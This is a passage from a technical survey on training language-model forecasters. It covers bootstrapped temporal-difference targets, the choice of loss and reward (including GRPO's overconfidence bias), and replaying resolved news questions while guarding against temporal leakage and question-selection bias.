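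Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio (2021), in *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss*, had already used a similar loss on images. Their network gives a provisional answer at each stage of processing, and they trained these answers toward a λ-weighted mix of later answers and the correct label. On all three image datasets they tried, λ = 1 gave the lowest accuracy. They attribute this to penalising the network for errors it cannot yet avoid, like expecting a forecaster to predict 31 December's weather as accurately on 1 December as on 30 December. They used λ = 0 for the rest of the paper because it was simple and needed no tuning, though it wasn't the best value on every dataset. The image doesn't change, so later answers reflect more computation but no new evidence. The experiment therefore supports using the loss in deep networks but has little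 bearing on how news should change a forecast.

### What carries over to news forecasting

Sutton proved convergence for linear models in which each state has its own independent input, which amounts to a table with one number per state. Maystre and colleagues also prove their results for tables, and they acknowledge that the proofs no longer strictly apply when a large language model replaces the table. For a model that reads news, the case for TD learning therefore rests on the pooling argument and on experiments with other kinds of data.

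Pooling is also harder with news. A prompt that contains every article about a bill is unique, so no two bills ever reach the same state. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point with their shop example, where TD learning does no better than direct training if the checkout state also records which page the visitor came from. A language model can still pool to the extent that it treats similar prompts alike, but nobody can directly observe how much it does this.

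Short summaries would group more bills together, and dozens might match "out of committee, floor vote in December, leadership in favour". But a summary can omit something that matters, which biases TD learning. Sutton's example is a bad position that always leads to a win when the player reaches it from one particular place. Similarly, if a bill's sponsors secured the votes in an August deal and the November summary leaves it out, training lowers a September forecast that took the deal into account. The same thing happens when older articles drop out of a later prompt. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how best to balance the two risks.

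The chains will also be much shorter, because a news forecaster has to search and reason afresh for each date. A text classifier makes a prediction at every token in a single pass, and half the OHSUMED abstracts have at least 270 tokens. Every training example in the text experiments also came with its correct category, so the experiments did not test whether the method can learn from unresolved questions.

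Questions with a moving deadline need a different chain. Sutton and Tanner trained predictions of what a random walk would show an exact number of steps ahead. The target for the 25-step prediction was the 24-step prediction made one step later, and likewise for shorter horizons. With 50 steps of experience and repeated passes through the data, the error of direct training rose from 0.205 for one-step predictions to 0.297 for 25-step ones, while the TD method's error fell from 0.205 to 0.129. They found neither method clearly better when both learned as the data arrived. Similarly, the target for "Will the bill pass within 90 days?" on 1 September is the forecast for "within 60 days" on 1 October, provided the bill has not passed by then.

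### How the chain can run away

A neural network uses the same weights for its September and October forecasts, so raising the September forecast can also raise the October forecast that serves as its target. Training then raises the September forecast again. This doesn't happen in a table, which stores each forecast separately.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with a standard example. A model with a single weight, *w*, predicts *w* for one state and 2*w* for the state that follows. The correct prediction for both is 0. If training updates only the earlier state, it moves *w* toward 2*w*, which moves the target twice as far. Starting from 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, and without discounting future values, the weight goes to 1.1, then 1.21, and grows without limit. If training also updates the later state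 as often as the process visits it, the weight returns to 0.

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but they can still drift toward 0 or 1. Suppose the log-odds of the October forecast are always twice those of the September forecast. When the September forecast is 0.60, its target is 0.69. Once it reaches 0.69, its target is 0.84. Both forecasts approach 1 without any evidence that bills pass.

The danger arises when shared weights, bootstrapping and off-policy data coincide, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, data are off-policy when they come from a different way of acting from the one being evaluated. A forecaster takes no actions, but its training set can be unrepresentative in a similar way. Open questions supply many pairs of September and October forecasts but no outcomes to correct the October ones. A developer who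 favours the questions with the largest revisions creates another imbalance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that convergence is guaranteed when the data are representative and the model is linear.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often this happens by training game-playing networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, repeating each three times. With plain Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the value of each possible action, 61% of runs produced estimates larger than any score the game allowed. None became infinite, though many passed a million before returning to plausible values. Runs went wrong less often when the target covered more steps before bootstrapping, and more often when training favoured examples with large errors. Larger networks were less stable, which the researchers had not expected. Q-learning takes the highest of several noisy estimates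 as its target, which inflates values. A forecaster has no such step, so its risk is probably lower than 61%.

Freezing a copy of the model to compute the targets helps because training is then ordinary regression on fixed numbers for many updates, until the developer refreshes the copy. A stop-gradient alone does not keep the targets fixed, since the later forecast changes as soon as the shared weights do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits frozen copies, together with training on stored past experience, with making deep Q-learning stable enough to use, though some instability remained.

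Frozen copies do not always prevent divergence. In the one-weight example they only slow it, and the weight can double at each refresh. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that training can converge even with off-policy data and neural networks if the interval between refreshes is well chosen and some mild conditions hold. The result requires a learning rate that does not shrink to zero. If the rate does shrink to zero, frozen copies make no difference in the long run. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) shows that adding a penalty on large weights makes several linear methods converge that would otherwise diverge.

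Freezing the targets is also the convenient choice for a language model that forecasts news. The developer runs the model on every date, stores the forecasts, trains on them, then runs it again for new ones. Raising λ is a further safeguard because more of the target then comes from the outcome, which doesn't depend on the model's weights.

### Choosing lambda and the dates

No experiment has established the best settings for news questions. The results above suggest the following procedure.

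1. Set aside resolved questions from a later period than the training questions, and decide which forecasts matter most. On OHSUMED the best λ depended on how much of the text the model had read, so a value that suits November's forecasts may not suit September's.

2. Space the dates so that news moves the forecast by more than chance does. To measure chance, run the model several times on the same September prompt. If the answers scatter by 0.05 and monthly revisions are typically 0.15, monthly dates work. If weekly revisions are only 0.04, use wider spacing or average several runs. Fix the dates in advance, because picking them after seeing where the forecasts jumped makes the revisions predictable.

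3. Choose values of λ by the weight they leave on the outcome, which is λ multiplied by itself once for each later forecast. September has two later forecasts, so values of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give the outcome weights of 0, 0.25, 0.49, 0.81 and 1. Fortnightly dates would double the number of later forecasts, and λ would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 to keep the weight at 0.25. The best values for whole texts in Maystre and colleagues, 0.80 to 0.98, applied to steps of one token and say little about steps of a month.

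4. Train a model for each λ from the same starting weights and on the same questions, and repeat each run. Include λ = 1, which is ordinary training on outcomes at several dates. When λ is low, train November's forecasts first and recompute them before using them as October's targets.

5. Compare the models' Brier scores against outcomes, separately for each date. The distance between successive forecasts is a poor guide, because a low λ shrinks it by design. If two values score about the same, take the higher one, which depends less on the later forecasts being right. Repeat the comparison as more questions resolve, since the best weight on outcomes grows with their number.

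6. After each refresh, compare the average forecast at each date with the share of resolved questions that ended in yes. If the two drift apart, train longer between refreshes, raise λ, or add more chains that end in an outcome.

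## Choosing the loss when the target is a probability

With λ at 0.5, the bill's September forecast of 0.30 has a target of 0.675. If the model trained on that bill alone, almost any loss would eventually bring the forecast to 0.675. But it trains on many bills that looked alike in September and diverged afterwards, and it has to give them all the same September forecast. The loss determines whether that forecast settles at the average of their targets, which is the only value that satisfies the martingale condition, or at another value, such as the median.

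### Losses that recover the average

Write *f* for the earlier forecast and *q* for the later one, which varies across bills with the same September evidence. The expected squared error is

E[(*f* − *q*)²] = (*f* − E[*q*])² + Var(*q*)

The last term doesn't depend on *f*, so the error is smallest when *f* equals E[*q*], the average later forecast. Cross-entropy has the same minimum because it is linear in the target:

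E[H(*q*, *f*)] = −E[*q*] log *f* − (1 − E[*q*]) log(1 − *f*) = H(E[*q*], *f*)

Any strictly proper scoring rule can be adapted to a target probability *q* by scoring *f* as if the bill had passed and again as if it had failed, then weighting the two scores by *q* and 1 − *q*. The weighted score is linear in *q*, so the best forecast depends only on the average of *q*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the use of these rules for both estimating probabilities and grading forecasts.

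Many papers describe the cross-entropy loss as the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The two differ only by a term that depends on the target *q* alone, so they train the model identically when the targets are frozen.

Squared error corrects a confident mistake much more slowly than cross-entropy does. In a network that outputs log-odds, the gradient is *f* − *q* for cross-entropy and 2(*f* − *q*)*f*(1 − *f*) for squared error. If the forecast is 0.02 and the target is 0.45, the squared-error gradient is only 4% as large as the cross-entropy gradient. However, cross-entropy becomes infinite if the forecast is exactly 0 and the target is not.

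Minimizing absolute error, |*f* − *q*|, moves the forecast to the median of the targets. Raising *f* slightly brings it closer to every target above it and moves it the same distance away from every target below, so it settles where half the targets are on each side. In the earlier example, one bill in five has a November forecast of 0.80 and the rest have 0.175, so training would lower a correct September forecast from 0.30 to the median, 0.175. With outcomes as targets, the forecast would fall to 0 whenever fewer than half the bills pass.

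The median is useful for combining repeated runs on a single date. Five runs on the same November prompt start from the same evidence, so most of the variation between them is noise, and the median limits the effect of one bad run. A developer can use that median as *q* and train the September forecast toward it with squared error.

### Reverse KL divergence

Distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher, often uses the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped:

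D(*f* ‖ *q*) = *f* log(*f*/*q*) + (1 − *f*) log((1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*))

This reverse KL divergence is convenient for language models because a developer can estimate it from text that the student writes. Applied to the forecast itself, however, it does not recover the average. Setting the derivative of its expected value to zero gives

log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = E[log(*q*/(1 − *q*))]

The student's log-odds therefore equal the average of the teacher's log-odds. Equivalently, *f* is the normalised geometric mean of the *q* values, which is their geometric mean divided by the sum of that mean and the geometric mean of the 1 − *q* values.

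Suppose a pending vote will move the later forecast to either 0.99 or 0.30, with equal probability. The earlier forecast should be the mean, (0.99 + 0.30)/2 = 0.645. Minimizing reverse KL instead takes the geometric mean for each outcome and normalizes. The geometric means are √(0.99 × 0.30) = 0.545 for yes and √(0.01 × 0.70) = 0.084 for no, which gives a forecast of 0.545/(0.545 + 0.084), or about 0.87. If the later forecasts are calibrated, this error adds 0.049 to the expected Brier score.

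The reverse-KL answer depends heavily on how close the more confident forecast is to certainty. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 raises the right answer by less than 0.005 but moves the reverse-KL answer from 0.87 to 0.95. The error is small when the forecasts are less extreme. For the October forecast, which later rises to 0.80 or falls to 0.10, reverse KL gives 0.40 where 0.45 is right. Reverse KL is therefore riskiest when the teacher has seen later news that almost settles some questions. It also cannot use a real outcome as its target, because the divergence from a target of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite unless the forecast already matches it.

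### Scoring a forecast without an outcome

Researchers who study human forecasters have a similar problem, because they may need to pay or rank people long before a question resolves. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, propose scoring a forecast against a proxy, a number that stands in for the outcome. Their quadratic rule gives a score of 1 − (*f* − *q*)², where *q* is now the proxy. They prove that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the event's true probability on average. Individual proxies can still be far off. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, so ordinary scoring is a special case.

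Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which people forecast geopolitical events. The data included 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. Their proxy was the average forecast on each question, moved further from 0.5. They used the rule to pick the better of two forecasters, then checked each pick against the pair's scores on 30 other resolved questions. When they used four or fewer questions to make the pick, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes. When they used 30, picks based on the proxy agreed with the check 65% of the time, compared with 71% for picks based on outcomes. The proxy is less noisy than outcomes but more biased, and the same tradeoff determines when a later forecast makes a good training target.

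They pushed the average away from 0.5 because different people hold different evidence. In their example, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands tails 80% of the time. Two people each toss it once in private, see heads and forecast a 0.68 probability of heads on the next toss, but their combined evidence justifies about 0.76. Repeated runs of one model on one fixed prompt share the same evidence, so a developer who averages them should not make this adjustment.

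A forecaster who can influence the proxy may have a reason to lie. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address this with a market that never needs an outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the final forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome. A participant who moves the forecast from *f*₀ to *f* receives

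*r* log(*f*/*f*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *f*)/(1 − *f*₀))

Someone who moves the bill's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 earns 0.28 if the market closes at 0.80 and loses 0.18 if it closes at 0.10. The last few participants get a flat fee instead.

This payment gives participants an incentive to exaggerate. Cross-entropy is lower when two forecasts agree near certainty than when they agree near 0.5, so a participant gains by moving the final forecaster toward an extreme. Hiding the report from the final forecaster removes that incentive but creates one to shift the report toward what everyone already believed, because the final forecaster then lacks the participant's private evidence.

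Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is nevertheless each participant's best strategy, provided the others are honest and enough people forecast afterwards. Their proof assumes that participants are rational, care only about expected payment, share prior beliefs and hold evidence that is independent given the outcome. Each piece of evidence must also be informative but not overwhelming. If each participant has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, their formula requires six later participants, whose evidence then outweighs any influence one false report could have.

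The market also has equilibria in which everyone repeats the same number whatever they know. Traders earn nothing in these equilibria because nobody improves on the previous forecast, whereas honest forecasting pays something on average. Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, doubts that ordinary markets would work if they resolved on their own final price, because that price has no fundamental value behind it. The survey describes a market on scientific replications that organisers resolved this way after delays. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, but its traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether self-resolution works.

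Training can also reward exaggeration, even without any intent to mislead. The cross-entropy between two forecasts of 0.50 is 0.69, but between two forecasts of 0.99 it is 0.06, so without a stop-gradient on the later forecast, training can lower the loss by pushing both forecasts toward certainty. The later forecast can also shift if its prompt includes the model's earlier answer. A developer can leave that answer out and keep the evidence behind it. Unlike the final forecaster in the market, the October model then loses no information, because it still has all the evidence the September model had.

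### Rewards for sampled forecasts

A model that reasons in text and then writes "30%" produces its forecast by sampling words, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the loss through the written number. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same prompt several times, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. To train a forecast *f* toward a later forecast *q*, the reward can be −(*f* − *q*)².

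Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method of this kind. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation makes forecasts overconfident.

In one experiment, a toy model answered 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of yes. The model chose forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99 and was rewarded by the log score. After training with GRPO, it forecast 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards was removed. In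 a second experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters was trained to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments the share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5 hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The distortion arises because every answer in a group faces the same outcome. If the true probability is *p*, the division in effect changes the weight on yes from *p* to *p*/σ₁ and the weight on no from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)/σ₀. Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spreads of the group's rewards after a yes and after a no. When the answers cluster near *f*, the log score varies in proportion to 1/*f* after a yes and 1/(1 − *f*) after a no. The odds that the model is trained toward are then

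*p*/(1 − *p*) × *f*/(1 − *f*)

For bills with a true chance of 0.30, a model that starts at 0.30 is pushed toward odds of (3/7)², or a probability of about 0.16. Once the model reaches 0.16, the target falls to 0.07, and it keeps falling toward 0. The Brier score gives the same formula, so switching to it does not help.

*AlphaBet* (Ye and colleagues) extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers. For fixed evidence and a given outcome *k*, the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards approach fixed values as the group grows. The update then becomes the ordinary update divided by (σₖ + a small constant), where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards under outcome *k*. Averaged over outcomes, this moves the forecast toward altered probabilities, each proportional to the true probability divided by that same sum. The altered probabilities match the true ones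 only if all the σₖ are equal. With several answers, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability between options.

They also trained a 106-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division, keeping everything else the same. With the Brier score as the reward, the final Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the log score as the reward, the final Brier scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Roughly half of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers (121 with the division and 3 without it). Under the log reward, the numbers of unusable answers were similar, so nearly all of the gap came from the probabilities. Under both rewards, accuracy on the most likely answer did not differ significantly with and without the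 division.

Neither paper tests a later forecast as the target, but a short calculation suggests that the distortion persists in a different form. When a group's answers cluster around *f*, the differences between their rewards are proportional to the distance from *f* to *q*. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that distance and leaves only its direction. Each later forecast then pushes *f* up or down by the same amount, as it would under absolute error, so *f* moves toward the median of the later forecasts. For the September bills, *f* would move toward 0.175 instead of 0.30. The bias is most extreme when the targets are outcomes, because the median of a set of zeros and ones is normally 0 or 1. If the answers are widely scattered, the distance still has some effect, and the bias should be smaller.

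There is no such bias if the same evidence always leads to the same later forecast, because the average and median are then equal. That is rarely true of news, so removing the division is safer. Bereket and Leskovec briefly consider training on estimated probabilities instead of outcomes, but object that reliable estimates may not exist in advance and that the model would have less opportunity to improve on them. These are also the main reasons to keep real outcomes in a bootstrapped chain.

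Levy came to regret a rescaling step that used this same division. The division pushes forecasts toward the extremes, so it cannot by itself explain why Levy's outcome-trained models settled at 50%.

### Which proper score?

The true probability has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, but two such rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.70, where a forecast of 0.79 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.60 but a worse expected log score. A model's forecasts are always imperfect during training, so the choice of rule could affect what it learns.

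Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, on the same 7,076 resolved yes-or-no news questions, using a different score as the reward for each copy. They used GRPO without the division and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty would trade forecast quality against staying close to the original.

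Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²). Of the beta scores, Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5. Each model then answered 965 new questions five times. The Brier scores here are on the 0-to-1 scale.

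| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five rewards significantly improved the Brier score. Beta(8,8) helped least, perhaps because its weight is concentrated near 0.5 and only 28.5% of the questions resolved yes. The log and Brier rewards produced Brier scores too close to rank. When Turtel and colleagues repeated those two conditions with three random seeds each, the order reversed, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average calibration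 error of 0.043 against 0.066.

The difference was clearer in a statistical model that separates systematic bias, useful information and random noise. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models used more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Bias matters more than noise in a later forecast that serves as a target, which slightly favours the log score for training the forecasts at the end of the chain. The developer can reduce noise by combining runs. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score of all six models, for instance from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for a Brier-trained model.

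Developers often put a floor under the log score so that a single confident mistake cannot dominate training, a precaution the Brier score doesn't need. Ye and colleagues show that a floored log score is no longer proper, which matters for rare events. With a floor at 0.001, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.0005 chance gets a better expected score by answering 0 than by answering 0.0005.

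### Choosing a loss

| Loss or reward | What it elicits | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average later forecast | A safe default, especially for rare events |
| Cross-entropy or forward KL | Average later forecast | When confident mistakes need fast correction; freeze the target |
| Absolute error | Median later forecast | Not across different questions; a median can combine repeated runs on one date |
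| Reverse KL | Normalised geometric mean | Only when the same earlier evidence always leads to nearly the same later forecast |
| Proper score with GRPO, average subtracted only | Average later forecast | When the model writes its forecast as text |
| Proper score with GRPO, also divided by standard deviation | Close to the median; 0 or 1 when outcomes are the targets | Avoid for forecasting |

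## Replaying past questions with dated evidence

All these losses need an earlier and a later forecast of the same question. Collecting the bill's three forecasts as events unfold would take two months. A developer can instead take a question that has already resolved and recreate what was known on each date by limiting what the model can read. This is difficult because the documents, the search engine and the list of questions all come from a time when the outcome was known.

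### The procedure

For the bill, the steps are as follows.

1. Fix the question. The wording, the deadline of 31 December and the rule for deciding the answer stay the same on every date.

2. Choose the dates by a rule that ignores later events, such as the first of each month.

3. On each date, let the model search every document that existed by then and nothing later.

4. Run the model afresh on each date, several times, without the outcome or its own earlier answers. Store each prompt and the documents the model read along with the probability, because training will reuse them.

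5. Pair each forecast with the next one, and the last with the outcome.

Ye and colleagues built Forecast-Dojo to replay past questions with dated evidence. It combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million English-language news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. On each forecast date, a model can search the articles, read them in full and run Python code. The software removes articles dated after the forecast date before it ranks the rest, and it checks an article's date again when the model opens it.

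The number of forecast dates is the square root of the number of eligible days, rounded, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 16 eligible days gets four dates and one with 49 gets seven, which keeps long events from dominating the data. The last two days before the market closes are not eligible, because reports on the closing day may already give the result and time zones make it unclear where the day before ends. If trading on the bill ran from 1 September to 31 December, there would be 120 eligible days and ten forecast dates.

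Ye and colleagues split the events by time and dropped those that crossed the boundary. The 1,338 training events opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and the 230 evaluation events between March and May 2026. A random split could train the model on a December vote and then test it on a November question that the vote answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the same leak can occur within a training set, where a model that learns who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practises forecasting only a short way beyond the events it has just learned.

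As a first test of training, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on the searches and forecasts of a 235-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's Brier score on the evaluation events improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on the 0-to-2 scale, only slightly better than the 0.771 from giving every answer equal probability. It also learned from a stronger model rather than from its own later forecasts.

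### Is the later forecast better informed?

A calibrated model's expected Brier score falls from one date to a later one by exactly the average squared revision in its forecasts. In the earlier example of bills forecast at 0.30 in September, the expected score was 0.21 in September and 0.1475 in November, and the difference of 0.0625 is the average squared revision. If a model makes large revisions but its score does not improve, it is mostly reacting to noise or misreading the news.

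When the twelve models in Forecast-Dojo could search, their average Brier score improved as events unfolded, from 0.670 in the first third to 0.606 in the last. Without tools, it stayed near 0.769. The models without tools also knew the date, so their scores should have improved too if later dates were easier to forecast. Between consecutive dates, the score with search improved by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. The market's score improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438, though traders may have had information that the archive lacks.

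Two other studies found little improvement over time. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved search results from four services every two days for 150 open questions, then replayed them to the models after the questions resolved. The search results helped the models on every date, but the models' scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached. The questions closed within two weeks, and most were about sports and culture. The search results often missed the information that moved the market, such as album sales data.

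In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed 216 Polymarket questions against a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, by up to 23%. But moving the cutoff from a quarter of the way through each market's life to the end barely changed the scores of the two models tested this way. On entertainment questions, the archive often made forecasts worse. Most of these questions asked whether a song would reach number one, nearly all resolved no, and the models mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence of a yes.

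Forecast-Dojo may show more improvement partly because it kept an event only if a language model judged the archive's evidence sufficient two days before the close. This rule favours events with informative late news. A developer should therefore compare scores by forecast date on their own questions, separately for each topic, before using later forecasts as targets.

### How later news gets into old documents

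Search results filtered by date can still contain information from after the cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions, setting the cutoff at the date each question opened. About a third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave a strong clue to the answer, and for 41% and 55% respectively, at least one page stated it outright. A language model labelled the pages, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of a sample. Leaks were more common for older cutoffs, presumably because those pages have had longer to change.

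Leaks most often happen because publishers update a page without changing its date. One missile database, first published in 2017, listed launches through 2023. An old article may also include a box of links to newer ones. Some timestamps are wrong, such as on a page marked "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer. For example, if a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, a reader can infer that there was none by 2024.

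Search rankings can also leak later information, even when every page is unchanged. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date became associated with US politics only with the Capitol riot in 2021. A search engine may also rank an obscure August article about the bill's sponsor first because the deal it describes later proved decisive. Checking the article's date would not reveal the leak. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or an older ranking model, although the results would be somewhat worse.

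ForecastGym gives the cleanest measure of how much date-filtered search leaks, because Tao and colleagues had saved what the search services returned before the events. After the events resolved, they repeated the searches for 60 questions with date filters on. Depending on the service, the new results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions. The saved results were flagged as doing so for 10%, mostly because of false alarms or answers that were already public. One model's Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, improved from 0.224 with the saved results to 0.137 and 0.080 with filtered results from two of the services. The market scored 0.176 over the full question set.

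A second filter that reads each page removes most leaks. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model caught 320 of the 341 leaks that a later audit identified, but it also discarded 577 clean results. About 1.5% of the results it kept still leaked. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a rate of 1.37%, and *AIA Forecaster* about 1.65%. These rates are per search result, and a model reads many results for each question, so leaks affect a larger share of questions. In *Agentic Forecasting*, they reached 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%. *AIA Forecaster* found no material effect on its scores, but a chain of forecasts on ten dates has many more chances to include a leak.

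Filtering can also bias the evidence that remains. Suppose an August article reported that the bill was dead, and its publisher later added that the bill had passed. The filter removes the whole article, including the original report, which a forecaster in September would have read. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes forecasts look better than they should.

An archive saved at the time is safer because nobody can edit the stored copies, but it still depends on correct dates. Forecast-Dojo dates 58.6% of its articles by a publication timestamp, 28.3% by a modification timestamp and 13.1% by when the crawler saved them. An article published on 30 August could have changed before the crawler saved it on 5 September, yet it would still be dated 30 August. Filtering every article by its crawl date would prevent this, but some articles would become available a few days late. Ye and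 colleagues instead had a language model read the 15 most relevant articles for each event and dropped the event if the model found a leak.

Saving search results while questions are open, as Tao and colleagues did, preserves the text and the ranking, but it means waiting for the questions to resolve. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by excluding news and the open web. For the bill, a developer could rely on the legislature's dated records. Official figures need similar care because a database may show only revised values. Paleka and colleagues cite the example of Enron, which restated several years of earnings in 2002.

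### Leakage into the earlier forecast

The later forecast's prompt can include information that appeared after the earlier forecast's date, but the earlier forecast's prompt should not. Suppose the search for a 1 September forecast returns a page later edited to say that the bill passed, and the model forecasts 0.95. The forecast gets an excellent Brier score only because the model read the answer. If the target is the outcome, training rewards the model for finding such pages, which will not exist when it forecasts open questions. If the target is an October forecast of 0.45 made without leaked information, training lowers the 0.95 and teaches the model to discount a plain report that the bill has passed.

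The same page in October's prompt would not harm the September forecast. It would move the target closer to the outcome, and the method is meant to train forecasts toward better-informed targets. In a chain, however, training also moves the October forecast toward November's, so October's prompt must also exclude news from after its date. Such news is safe only in prompts that the developer uses to produce targets and never trains on. Even there, it makes later forecasts look more accurate than they will be on open questions.

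Leakage often shows up as an earlier forecast that is almost as accurate as the later one, or much more accurate than the market on the same date. It can happen even when the documents contain no later information, because the model may remember the outcome from its training data.

### Questions chosen because of what happened

A set of resolved questions can reveal answers even if none of the documents contain later information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question had resolved by 2025 can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another dataset.

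The bill question has the same problem. If a developer collects resolved questions on 1 December, the set includes bills that passed in November, but questions about bills that have not passed stay open until 31 December, so every resolved bill question is a yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the collection date. Bootstrapping is another remedy, because it can keep the open questions in the set and use their latest forecasts as targets.

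Questions written from later news are also biased, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used only news published before the forecast date to write its questions, and excluded articles with missing or ambiguous timestamps. A separate model with access to later news decided the answers. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 5,120 such questions improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 later Metaculus questions. This supports replay as a source of training questions but does not test bootstrapping, because each question had a single forecast date.

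Attempts to improve a question set can introduce the same bias. Forecast-Dojo excludes events whose market price stayed close to the actual outcome throughout. If an event's price stays at 0.03, the filter removes it when the answer is no and keeps it when the answer is yes. Another filter removes events whose price moved little, unless the net movement was toward the actual outcome. Suppose the prices of several bills start at 0.30, move to either 0.45 or 0.15, and stay there until the data end. This filter would keep a bill at 0.45 only if it passed and a bill at 0.15 only if it failed. The two filters removed only 188 of 1,965 training candidates, which limits the harm. Tao and colleagues avoided this bias by excluding markets priced below 10% or above 90% while the questions were still open.

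Hindcast balances its questions between yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets in its pool were no. If balancing changed nothing else, bills with a true chance of 0.30 would resolve yes about 67% of the time in the balanced set. Hindcast uses the questions only for testing, but a model trained on their outcomes would learn to forecast probabilities that are far too high.

### Dates chosen by price movements

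Forecast-Dojo divides each event's eligible days into equal periods and picks one date from each, based mostly on how far the market price moved that day and partly on the volume of news. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where every model is tested on the same dates, but it is a problem for bootstrapping, because whether a day had the largest move of its period depends on how the price moved on later days.

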